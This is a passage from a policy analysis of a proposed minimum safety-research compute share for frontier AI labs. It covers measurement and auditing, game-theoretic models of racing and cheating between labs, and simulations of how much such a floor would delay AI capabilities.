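Compute is much easier to measure than risk. Leicht says that limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but also fairly easy to game. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence of how hard it is to measure results. METR, which evaluates AI models, had extensive access to the company and tried to establish how much AI had sped up its research. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations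 remained very uncertain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders could not check the reasoning. A company that needed to pass a risk assessment would have more reason to dispute the evidence.

Companies are looking for more exact measures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A lab would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, but pointed out that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a model could become more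 capable without any change in its loss. Loss also measures only capability, so somebody would still have to judge whether a lab had reached the milestone for understanding and monitoring its models.

A compute share is easier to measure, but it may be a poor guide to safety. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs far less compute than training frontier models, so the share does not directly show how much effort goes into safety. Anthropic reported a share of 6 percent, so the caveat serves its interests, but it is plausible. A 25 percent floor could push a lab to favour safety research that uses many chips over research that needs careful thought.

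#### Judgement and political abuse

Westover expects that if auditors have no agreed method, companies under pressure to continue will usually be allowed to, and the public will see dangerous work approved. A regulator also needs enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that one proposed gate of this kind would constrain developers only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had the capacity to keep pace with every frontier release. A minimum share also requires judgement about which research counts as safety, but it applies from the first day, without waiting for an agency to assess each model.

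The AI Futures Project also considers compute rules harder to abuse, because they apply equally to every frontier company. An official could still take a bribe to overlook a violation, but investigators could compare the records with the limit. It is much harder to prove that an assessor's estimate of risk was biased.

When a decision rests on judgement, outsiders have trouble telling caution from favouritism. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes a case from June 12, 2026, when the Trump administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. The administration was concerned about the model's hacking abilities, but much of the online commentary speculated about the government's motives. However, the administration acted under existing powers, and a compute floor would not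 have stopped it. LawAI concludes that Congress needs to create a proper framework for such decisions, and Amodei likewise wants a well-defined administrative process. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls in the current state of risk assessment, but still thinks the government should have the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust the companies.

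#### Long-run research

A company trying to keep its risk low this month will pay for monitoring and access controls before it pays for research that might take years. The AI Futures Project lists this among the weaknesses of its own ideal regime. The threat of tougher limits later would give the company some reason to invest early, but only if its executives believed the government would carry it out.

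A share supports research whether or not that research helps with the next assessment. It also avoids a bad incentive that Westover sees in safety cases: if a bad test result could halt a company, the company has reason not to run its models on tasks where they might misbehave, such as hacking tests. But a share doesn't guarantee long-run work, since a company could use all the compute to make its current product more reliable.

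### Combining the rules

Suppose the large lab had to use 5 percent of its compute for safety research and also had to show adequate safeguards before passing certain capability thresholds. With 400 units of compute, it would have to use 20 for safety research every year, however safe its models seemed. Some of that compute could go towards the unsolved problem of making a convincing safety case. If 20 units was too little, or the lab had used them on useless work, the required result would still oblige it to do more or stop.

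Auditing both rules would cost less than twice as much as auditing one. Lifland argues that even a rule about safeguards usually requires auditors to verify how a company uses its compute, because the company could switch the safeguards off on hidden chips. Auditors could use the same compute records to check whether the company had met the 5 percent minimum.

This combination would still let the lab use the other 95 percent of its compute to race ahead before the first threshold. If the required result only delayed training runs, researchers could keep improving their algorithms in the meantime, and progress could jump once a run was approved. Lifland calls this a software overhang. A cap on capabilities compute would reduce it. Ideally, elifland and romeo would also add a delay before companies could use new models for AI research, because a cap slows progress immediately and a delay has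 more effect later.

Leicht thinks sustained pacing will need limits on inputs, safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, combined in sequence. The simplest version for a safety share would start with a low percentage now, while assessors learn to measure risk, and add a required result once they can defend their estimates. The government could then leave the percentage low if the required result proved reliable, or raise the percentage already in place if it did not.

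## Game theory: when rivals would keep to a floor

A floor that rival labs set among themselves will last only if each lab expects to do better by keeping to it than by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can help work out when that is true. Few of its models of AI races include a minimum safety share, but adding one takes a little algebra.

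### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

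A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

The authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Every team then picks the same s and wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster rises by ε. The gain and the loss balance at

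s = µ/(en).

With two teams, µ = 1 and an enmity (e) of 1, each team chooses a safety level (s) of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. Two teams with an enmity of only 0.5 would choose total safety.

This race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team learns its own capability. When every team's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, so a close rival forces it to lower its safety level.

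### Adding a floor

Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams might agree to move away from the equilibrium, but did not model such an agreement. Suppose the two teams that know nothing about capabilities agree never to go below s = 0.7. Each would still like to cut its safety, because a cut of ε would gain it 0.7ε and lose it 0.5ε, but the agreement forbids this, so both choose exactly 0.7. Both teams' scores fall by 0.2, so the team that would have won still wins. The chance of disaster falls from 50 to 30 percent, and each team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.35.

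A floor can raise the leader's safety even when the leader is already above it. In a public race with e = 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety of 0.3 without a floor, because the second team could drop to 0. With a floor of 0.25, the second team can drop no lower, so the leader can raise its safety to 0.55 and still win.

In the race without information, no team does more than the floor requires. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar result for rival powers that value relative capability over absolute safety, and so push alignment down to the minimum viable level. Safety therefore depends largely on where the parties set the floor. The race model can't help them choose, because it leaves out any harm from delay and so every team would vote for total safety.

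The model also assumes that safety effort always slows a lab down. But a lab that can take compute from serving customers might respond to a floor by racing harder, because safer AI makes speed less dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs competing for a commercial prize. When a rule raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the labs raise capabilities research from 50 to 75 percent, which is all that remains. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent. It would be about 4 percent if the labs also chose their capabilities share jointly. The labs in this model earn nothing from customers, so they lose nothing by diverting compute from them. Real labs would be more reluctant to do this, but they could still offset part of the floor.

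### Unequal labs and outsiders

A floor lowers every lab's score by the same amount only if the labs are alike. Suppose lab A has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for capabilities research, 5 for safety and 45 for customers. Lab B has 60 units and no customers, and uses 57 units for capabilities research and 3 for safety. Under a 25 percent floor on all compute, A can take its extra 20 units from customers and keep 50 for capabilities research. B has to take its extra 12 from capabilities research, which falls to 45. B had more capabilities compute than A before the floor and has less after it, so it has good reason to refuse.

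Labs of equal size could still differ in how productive their research is. If A's researchers learn twice as much about safety from each GPU-hour as B's, the same safety share leaves B's AI more dangerous, and B might win the race. Or if a third of B's safety work also improved its models, B would give up only two thirds as much speed as intended.

A developer also has more reason to race if it thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the Saviour's Trap, and its preliminary analysis suggests that unequal investment in safety research can produce it. A common floor might weaken this motive by narrowing the difference in safety.

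Developers outside the agreement are a more serious problem. In the earlier public race with e = 1 and a leader who is 0.3 ahead, the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If a floor of 0.5 binds only the leader, the rival can win with any safety level below 0.2. It would choose a level just under that, raising the chance of disaster to about 80 percent.

A member can keep to a floor of m and still beat an outsider only if its lead over that outsider is at least e × m. The agreement therefore has to include every developer that trails the leader by less than e × m, so a higher floor requires more members. A participation condition such as "four of the five largest labs" could fail if the lab left out were a close second.

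The rule is this sharp only because the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck, so a higher score only improves a country's odds of winning. They found that races are usually safer when small leads matter less. An outsider slightly ahead of the members would then be a smaller threat.

They also considered races in which the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. If both sides' precautions count equally and enmity is at its highest, countries that know nothing about capabilities take half as much care as when only the winner's precautions count. Each country's precautions still set it back just as much in the race, but they do only half as much to prevent a disaster. This strengthens the case for a common floor, since a lab in second place can also build a dangerous model.

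#### One lab acting alone

Models differ on how rivals respond when one lab holds back. According to UChicago Harris (2026), describing work by two of its scholars and a colleague, competitors should slow down too if one company can convincingly commit to more safety. In Gan's model of competing labs, the response depends on the size of the prize, and rivals may even speed up. Under that model's main assumptions, when one lab almost stops capabilities research, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of compute. This reduces risk by only 27 percent as much as applying the same limit to all three labs would.

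More labs generally make the race worse. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, the study behind the Harris article, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it from safety towards speed. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect the result to be worse than nothing, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. Such firms could sincerely ask for a rule that they would not follow alone.

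### Cheating and detection

A lab that has signed faces the choice again in every period. Let R be its payoff per period when everyone complies, T its payoff when it cheats alone, and P its payoff when everyone races openly, with T > R > P. Suppose the others discover cheating after k periods and then race for good. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a lab gives to the next period compared with this one. Complying is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. Cheating brings T for k periods and P after that, so complying is at least as good if

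R/(1 − δ) ≥ T(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) + δ^k × P/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. So δ has to be at least 0.5 if the others discover cheating after one period, and at least 0.79, the cube root of 0.5, if they need three.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate. Three correspond to terms in this formula. A shared upside raises R, a low advantage from cheating lowers T, and a shared downside lowers P. The other two, trust and low exposure (losing little if others cheat while you comply), don't appear because the formula assumes the others comply until they discover cheating.

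#### Why fast progress makes cheating more tempting

A lab has little reason to care about payoffs after the race is over. Suppose each period is a month, and the only reason to discount the future is the chance that somebody gains a decisive lead that month, making the agreement worthless. If that chance is 10 percent, δ is 0.9. With the same payoffs, the table shows how long detection could take before a lab would gain by cheating.

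| Chance each month that the race ends | Discount factor | Longest detection delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.95 | 13 months |
| 10% | 0.90 | 6 months |
| 20% | 0.80 | 3 months |
| 30% | 0.70 | 1 month |

Yearly reports would be enough only in the first row. Dean and Larsen suggest reports every two weeks, which could work in all four rows if auditors caught cheating in the first or second report.

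The table still makes the agreement look more stable than it is, because it assumes that a cheater returns to an equal race once the others find out. If cheating left it with a lasting lead worth 2 per period instead of 1, the right-hand side would rise to 2/3 and the required δ for k = 3 would rise to 0.87. If the lead were worth 3, as much as compliance, no lab with δ below 1 would comply.

When labs are unequal, some are more tempted to defect than others, and the agreement holds only if the most tempted lab complies. A lab in third place might get a payoff of only 2 from joint compliance. If detection takes three periods, that lab would need a δ of 0.91 to keep to the agreement, while the others would need 0.79.

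Experiments also suggest that developers who fall behind are more likely to break a floor. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game in which a safe move advances a company by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5, at the risk of losing everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led players to choose unsafe moves more often. A rival's unsafe move in the previous round also strongly predicted an unsafe choice, while the level of risk had no clear effect. The threat of retaliation against a developer that breaks the floor therefore seems realistic, but so does the risk that one breach would lead to others.

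#### How quickly others must find out

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how likely detection has to be rather than how long it takes. In Gan's model, two countries pause capabilities research, and one may secretly resume. The required chance of catching it in time is the same fraction, (T − R)/(T − P), or about 32 percent with Gan's payoffs of T = 3.2, R = 2.5 and P = 1. Detection at that rate makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68 percent of the time.

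The time available to respond to cheating shrinks even if both countries comply, because their compute keeps growing and a cheater could use it all at once. In Gan's example, a country six months behind a paused leader would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating at the start of the agreement, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. Less time to respond means more monitoring is needed, and after about 19 months the monitoring would cost more than the countries gain from cooperating. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, so evenly matched rivals need much better monitoring.

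A floor lets capabilities research continue, so these dates do not apply to it. But Gan's pause can last about 25 months instead of 19 if both countries also commit to verified, matched safety research, because this research makes cooperating more valuable and cheating less attractive.

Monitoring a floor could reveal rivals' capabilities, and in the original race model, public information about capabilities increased the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that, compared with each side knowing only its own capability, public information increases the danger only when small leads are highly decisive. Otherwise it reduces the danger, because rivals often discover that they are far apart and compete less. Labs could also report their safety shares without their total compute, which would reveal less about who is ahead.

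### How much danger it takes

Whether labs need a floor depends on how risky carelessness is. Han and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a population of teams that copy whichever strategy does best. Careless teams develop faster but may lose everything in a disaster. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) gives the thresholds. If careless teams are 1.5 times as fast, safe behaviour spreads by itself when the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78 percent. Below 1 − 1/1.5, or 33 percent, the teams are collectively better off being careless. They would gain from a rule they would not follow unprompted only when the risk is between these two thresholds.

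A floor that applied to everyone would therefore hold back some harmless work. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) extends the model by letting pairs of teams promise each other to act safely and punish violations. Teams facing little risk can choose not to sign. The weakness of these models is that they assume a disaster ruins only the careless team. If it also ruined careful ones, teams would probably need a rule in a wider range of cases.

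In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a disaster would hit both firms. Each firm chooses its speed of development, up to a maximum of 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is below that maximum. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge. If the danger is low, the firms cannot sustain a slower pace. If it is high, they can, however long each takes to see what the other is doing. If it is in between, they can sustain a slower pace only if each would discover soon enough that the other had sped up, and would then race.

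The tolerable delay depends heavily on the danger. With g = 0.5 and the profit assumptions from one of the paper's examples, the in-between range runs from 0.5 to 1 on the paper's danger scale. If the danger is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, the tolerable delay under the paper's formula is about seven times as long at 0.9 as at 0.6. Firms that take the danger lightly therefore need much faster monitoring. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, who see a company's models before the public does, could shorten the delay.

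Faster safety progress also makes restraint easier. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 in the same example would move the range down to between 0.25 and 0.5, so firms could keep to a slower pace even if the danger were half as great. A safety floor could speed up safety progress if the required research worked, though the paper treats that speed as given.

### Joining and renegotiating

Labs may want an agreement and still wait for another lab to act first. In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote them and model two firms that can each permanently stop development. Each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster monitoring can strengthen this preference by reducing what a firm loses by waiting,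 although very fast monitoring solves the problem.

A floor could avoid the wait by taking effect for everyone on the same day, once all the necessary developers have signed. A lab that signed would then be bound only if the others signed too. The disadvantage is that each necessary developer gets a veto, which it can use to demand a lower floor or an exemption.

Punishing a cheater with open racing also hurts the labs that punish it. Each would get 1 per period, compared with 3 if they forgave the cheater, and a lab that expects forgiveness has little reason not to cheat. The agreement could instead punish only the cheater, by making it keep to the floor for one period while the others do not. If the cheater got 0 in that period and the others got 5, they would gain from enforcing the penalty. If they discovered cheating after one period, a lab would gain 2 by cheating and lose 3 in the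 next period, so it would comply if δ were at least 2/3. That is stricter than the 0.5 required with permanent racing, but the threat is easier to believe. In practice, a lab caught below a 25 percent floor might owe a safety share of 40 percent for the next quarter while the others owed 10 percent.

In these models, an agreement with no consequences would not deter anyone. Gan applies the model of competing labs to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but has no penalties and does not limit speed, so each lab would gain as much from speeding up as before.

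The terms would also need revising as AI advanced. Gan gives the example of a rule that cheating must be detected within a year. At the start, this matches the 12 months the follower needs to catch up. After a year of the pause, the follower would need only 8.6 months, so detecting a breach after ten months would satisfy the rule but come too late. Scheduled reviews that progressively shorten the detection limit would help, but they would also give a lab that had fallen behind regular chances to demand a lower floor.

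### What the models cannot show

No one has measured the payoffs. The values 5, 3 and 1 are illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides the agreement model's values for survival and strategic control. The models can show that halving the detection delay helps, but not whether a particular lab would comply with a 25 percent floor.

Most of these models also make safety easier to achieve and harder to fake than it is in practice. In the race model, s is both a team's safety effort and the probability that its AI works. The results would not apply to a real lab that met its floor by relabelling other work as safety, or by doing safety research from which it learned nothing.

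Even with the right payoffs and honest reports, there may be more than one stable outcome. In Gan's agreement model and in the delayed-monitoring case of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, open racing remains an equilibrium even when cooperation is also one. Which one labs reach depends on what each expects the others to do. A model that treats a lab as a single calculating player leaves out much of what shapes those expectations, such as employees who might report a breach or a government that might step in.

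## Simulations: how far a floor would slow AI capabilities

A minimum safety share may not slow a lab at all if the lab takes the compute for safety work from serving customers. Most race models exclude this case by assuming that safety work always slows a lab. Even if the compute comes from capabilities research, a 25 percent floor would probably delay AI by months rather than years.

### A first estimate

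The example company in Dean and Larsen's proposal uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research and 4 percent for other research. To meet a 25 percent floor on all compute, it could move 21 points from the first to the second, which would leave 43 percent for capabilities. If its total compute triples every year, its capabilities compute would then run behind the old schedule by

12 × ln(64/43) / ln 3 ≈ 4.3 months.

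The company's capabilities compute would always be about four months behind where it would have been without the floor. If the company took the 21 points from serving customers instead, capabilities research would keep its 64 percent and the floor would cause no delay. This company could hardly do that, because it uses only about a fifth of its compute to serve customers. The lab in Gan's model could do it, because it starts with 45 percent of its compute serving customers.

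Four months is an upper limit on the delay, because the company keeps making progress at the slower pace. If the speed of capabilities research is proportional to the square root of its compute, as Gan assumes, a milestone 12 months away would arrive 1.9 months late, and one three years away would arrive 3.6 months late.

A floor reduces capabilities compute once, and that compute then grows as fast as before. A lasting fall in the growth rate would be more serious. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete. Growth could slow if the lab takes the safety compute from customers, because their payments help to buy new chips. If the lost revenue cut the growth of the lab's compute from threefold to 2.5-fold a year, the lab would take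 nearly five months longer to reach the compute it would otherwise have had after two years. Taking the compute from customers instead of capabilities research would then have saved no time.

### AI that speeds up its own development

AI now does some of the research, which is the biggest thing this arithmetic leaves out. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI, though METR would not be surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the old pace, a four-month delay holds back as much progress as an eight-month delay once did. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

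Automation also makes research more sensitive to a loss of chips. Under the formula Tadepalli uses (labour^0.55 × compute^0.45), cutting capabilities compute from 64 to 43 percent slows progress by 16 percent if people supply the labour. If AI systems running on the same chips supply all the labour, the cut reduces both inputs and slows progress by 33 percent. Tadepalli also argues that growth in research compute explains more than half of Anthropic's acceleration, which would support rules that restrict that compute.

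Some evidence points the other way. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute developers needed for 36 innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically. A lab that loses a third of its capabilities compute could drop its least promising experiments first. However, the compute needed for the more compute-intensive innovations doubled each year, so the past may be a poor guide to research that thousands of AI agents carry out at once.

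### Who should give up the compute

Gan's model is the most detailed attempt to compare the two sources of safety compute. It follows one lab through a takeoff period, which begins when AI fully automates coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed the lab keeps its starting shares of 50 percent for capabilities research, 5 for safety and 45 for customers. Total compute doubles every six months and the period lasts 18 months. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 at a speed of

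φ(F) × √(research share × total compute).

The factor φ(F) grows tenfold over the period because better models do research faster. Halving the research share delays the end of the period from month 18 to about month 22. By the same formula, cutting the share from 50 to 30 percent to meet a 25 percent floor would delay it to month 21.

In this model, the delay to a milestone depends only on when the lab would have reached it at full speed. Stronger feedback from AI to research makes the milestone arrive sooner, which shortens the delay in months, although each month of delay then holds back more progress.

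The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The hazard, or the chance per month of a catastrophe that has not yet happened, is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

Here h is the risk of spending a month at a given capability, k is the risk of each step to a higher one, and S is accumulated safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves all later danger. Each month S grows by

0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%)].

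Half of the learning at the starting share therefore needs no dedicated compute, and the other half has diminishing returns to it. Raising the safety share fivefold, from 5 to 25 percent, makes learning only 62 percent faster.

A regulator divides the compute to minimise the chance of catastrophe, within two limits. No capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might overtake the lab. Customers may lose services worth at most 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the takeoff period. A constant 25 percent floor taken from customers' share would break the second limit. Gan values services by the square root of the compute behind them, so cutting customers' share of compute from 45 to 25 percent would reduce the value of their services by 1 − √(25/45), or about 25 percent.

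#### The threshold

At the allocation Gan uses for the comparison, moving a unit of compute to safety reduces the hazard by 25 percent more if it comes from capabilities research than if it comes from customers. Slowing capabilities research gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each dangerous capability arrives. But it also postpones the end of the period, when the lab no longer needs capabilities research and can offer that compute to customers.

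The source of compute that loses less service for the same cut in hazard therefore depends on how much compute customers could use at the end. If they could use more than 63.5 percent of the lab's total, they have a lot to gain from an early finish, and the compute for extra safety should come from their share. Below that threshold, capabilities research should also give up compute. If customers could use all the released compute (95 percent of the total), each unit of lost service would cut the hazard by 0.084 when the compute comes from customers and 0.062 when it comes from research. If they could never use more than their original 45 percent, the figure for research would rise to 0.111.

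#### The baseline results

| Rule | Chance of catastrophe | Longest delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | 75% | none |
| Constant 14.8% for safety, taken from customers | 58% | none |
| Front-loaded safety, taken from customers | 51% | none |
| Front-loaded safety, with cuts to research allowed | 50% | 0.5 months |

The last row assumes that customers can't use the released compute. Under the front-loaded rules, the lab does much more safety research early in the takeoff than later. The best rule that takes compute from customers starts by giving safety more than a third of all compute and lowers that share to 5 percent by the time the lab is halfway to the final capability. Early knowledge protects against all later danger, and customers lose less early on because the lab's models are still weak and it has little compute. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead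 of 75 percent, the same approach reduces it to 14 percent.

In the baseline, almost all of the available benefit comes without slowing AI. The best timing is also the reverse of the AI Futures Project's plan, which starts with a low floor while the group tests its publication rules. In Gan's model, a high floor would be most valuable in those early months.

#### What drives the results

The model assumes that safety research works and doesn't test whether it does. Gan took the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project's illustration of a full-speed race, interpreted the group's 40 percent for a well-regulated race as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, and set the productivity of safety research to fit both numbers. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as that, taking compute from capabilities research would reduce the hazard by less than taking it from customers,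 because AI would spend longer at each dangerous level without researchers learning much.

Another strong assumption is that the danger ends with the takeoff period. When Gan tested a constant rule in a case where the danger continues, the chance of catastrophe was 99 percent. The model also has only one lab, whose compute grows at the same rate no matter how much customer revenue it gives up.

The threshold depends on how quickly customers' gains diminish as they get more compute. If they diminish faster than the square root implies, the threshold can rise above 100 percent, which means that the compute for safety should come from capabilities research no matter how much customers can use. A large research share also raises the threshold, because each point taken from it causes less delay. Above a research share of 64 percent, capabilities research is again the better source in every case.

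Anthropic may already be past that point. Gan calculates from the company's accounts that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, and concludes that Anthropic should fund extra safety work by slowing capabilities work. The 73 percent includes serving free users and some safety research, so the true research share could be below 64 percent.

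### The AI Futures Project's simulations

The AI Futures Project has used its own simulation of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate several kinds of slowdown. In August, the project simulated its full minimums (70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety, leaving 5 percent for capabilities), starting when AI fully automates coding.

The group also assumed a capabilities spillover, in which the safety research improves AI as much as another 5 percent of compute spent on capabilities would. Each GPU-hour of safety research therefore counts as a fifth of a GPU-hour of capabilities research, and the company's effective capabilities share is 10 percent rather than 5. With compute tripling every year, this doubling equals nearly eight months of compute growth (12 × ln 2 / ln 3). The group did not derive the one-fifth rate from data, so a large part of any delay from the plan depends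 on a guess.

Applying the same rate to a 25 percent floor on its own shortens the first estimate from 4.3 months to 3.3. With a floor at customers' expense, effective capabilities research in Gan's lab would rise from 51 to 55 percent and new capabilities would arrive up to three weeks early, so a floor could speed AI up slightly. Gan found that uncertainty about spillovers mattered far more than uncertainty about how well safety research works. If a regulator with an 11.5 percent service budget had to commit to a constant rule in advance, not knowing about the spillover could raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.9 percentage points. Without spillovers, its other uncertainties could raise that chance by at most 0.15 points.

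The group's later estimates cover a cap on capabilities research and several kinds of delay.

| Policy | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- |
| 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 | about a year |
| 60 to 90 days before a new model may do AI research | 2 months to a superhuman AI researcher, 3.5 to 5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 14 days before a new model may do AI research | 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same milestones |
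| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

The first row comes from Dean and Larsen. The others come from Lifland, whose figures are medians of wide distributions. The estimate of a year is plausible because it is below the simple formula's upper limit of 16 months for a fall from 66 to 15 percent. A 25 percent floor taken entirely from capabilities research would delay capabilities about as much as the 60-to-90-day waiting period, and much less than the cap.

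A waiting period can delay the later milestone by more than its own length, because every new model starts late on building its successor. For the same reason, it is more effective when progress is fast. In his estimates, Lifland generously assumes that the waiting period applies to every small improvement in a model, but companies might argue that most improvements are too minor to count.

All these delays depend on how soon dangerous AI would arrive without any policy. The AI Futures Project's forecasters all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and their median date for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything is July 2027. ronbodkin built a variant in which AI is slower to learn which measured improvements will be valuable in practice, and this moved the later milestone from June 2027 to February 2029. Because one assumption can change the dates this much, the simulations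 are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting when AI will reach a milestone.

### Delay as a purpose and as a cost

Some people would want a floor mainly to slow capabilities. The AI Futures Project notes that a safety minimum would do this by itself if the government set it high enough, and Amodei also wants a slower pace. A 25 percent floor would do little for them, because it would slow capabilities by only four months, and Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

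Others worry that a law requiring more safety research would sound harmless to voters, who might not realise that it also postponed new medicines. Amodei feels the harm of such delays personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, but he still wants to slow down. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) fears a much larger loss, arguing that a pause would probably bring an AI winter (a long period of little funding or progress) because AI progress depends on a wave of investment that would be hard to restart.

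That argument is much stronger against a pause than against a floor. Under a floor, companies could keep training models, and investors would still have a growing business to fund. Investors might lose confidence if the required share rose without warning, which is a reason to set the schedule of increases in advance.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If the extra safety research under a floor prevented one such setback, it could make up for much of the delay the floor causes, though this depends on whether the research is productive.

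A government could make the tradeoff explicit by stating where the compute for safety should come from. It could let companies choose, or forbid them to cut capabilities research or services to customers. Openly voting for delay might not be unpopular. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

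### Progress that builds up

A delay is worth less if companies can quickly make up the lost time. If a rule delays only training runs, companies can keep developing better algorithms and use them when the runs resume. Lifland warns of this software overhang, and it is why the group expects so little from a six-week delay to pretraining. China could also steal the unused algorithms before the runs resume. A floor that takes compute from capabilities research also takes it from the experiments behind these algorithms, so less unused progress builds up.

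*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* favours limits on research compute for a similar reason. It recommends a hard cap on each company's total, with a progressive tax below the cap, and describes six-month pauses in training as unattractive by themselves. If the total included compute for safety research, though, companies would have a reason to cut that research.

A floor could still leave a compute overhang, because the lab keeps adding chips. If a court struck the rule down, the example company could move its 21 points back to capabilities and have 49 percent more compute for that work the same day. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* recommends planning for the end of any limit on training, perhaps by relaxing it gradually. It also suggests that companies would not catch up completely, because they learn from each training run. A very large run goes better if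 they did one a tenth of the size a year earlier.

### The American lead over China

Opponents of a domestic slowdown worry that China would use the time to catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at about four to eight months. If Chinese developers kept their present speed, a four-month delay would erase at least half of that lead. But the group thinks Chinese developers depend so much on American models and algorithms that they would need about a year to catch up even if American companies stopped completely. It concludes that the United States could slow down alone for at most about a year. That is roughly the delay it expects from the 15 percent cap.

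Parrack argues that the more important lead is in chips, where the American advantage is about nine to one. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Since 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5, the square root of the compute ratio gives a rough estimate of how much each policy would slow the American lab. If a floor cut the share of its compute used for capabilities from 64 to 43 percent and the Chinese lab changed nothing, the American lab would still be about 1.5 times as fast. If that share were capped at 15 percent, the American lab would be slightly slower than the Chinese one.

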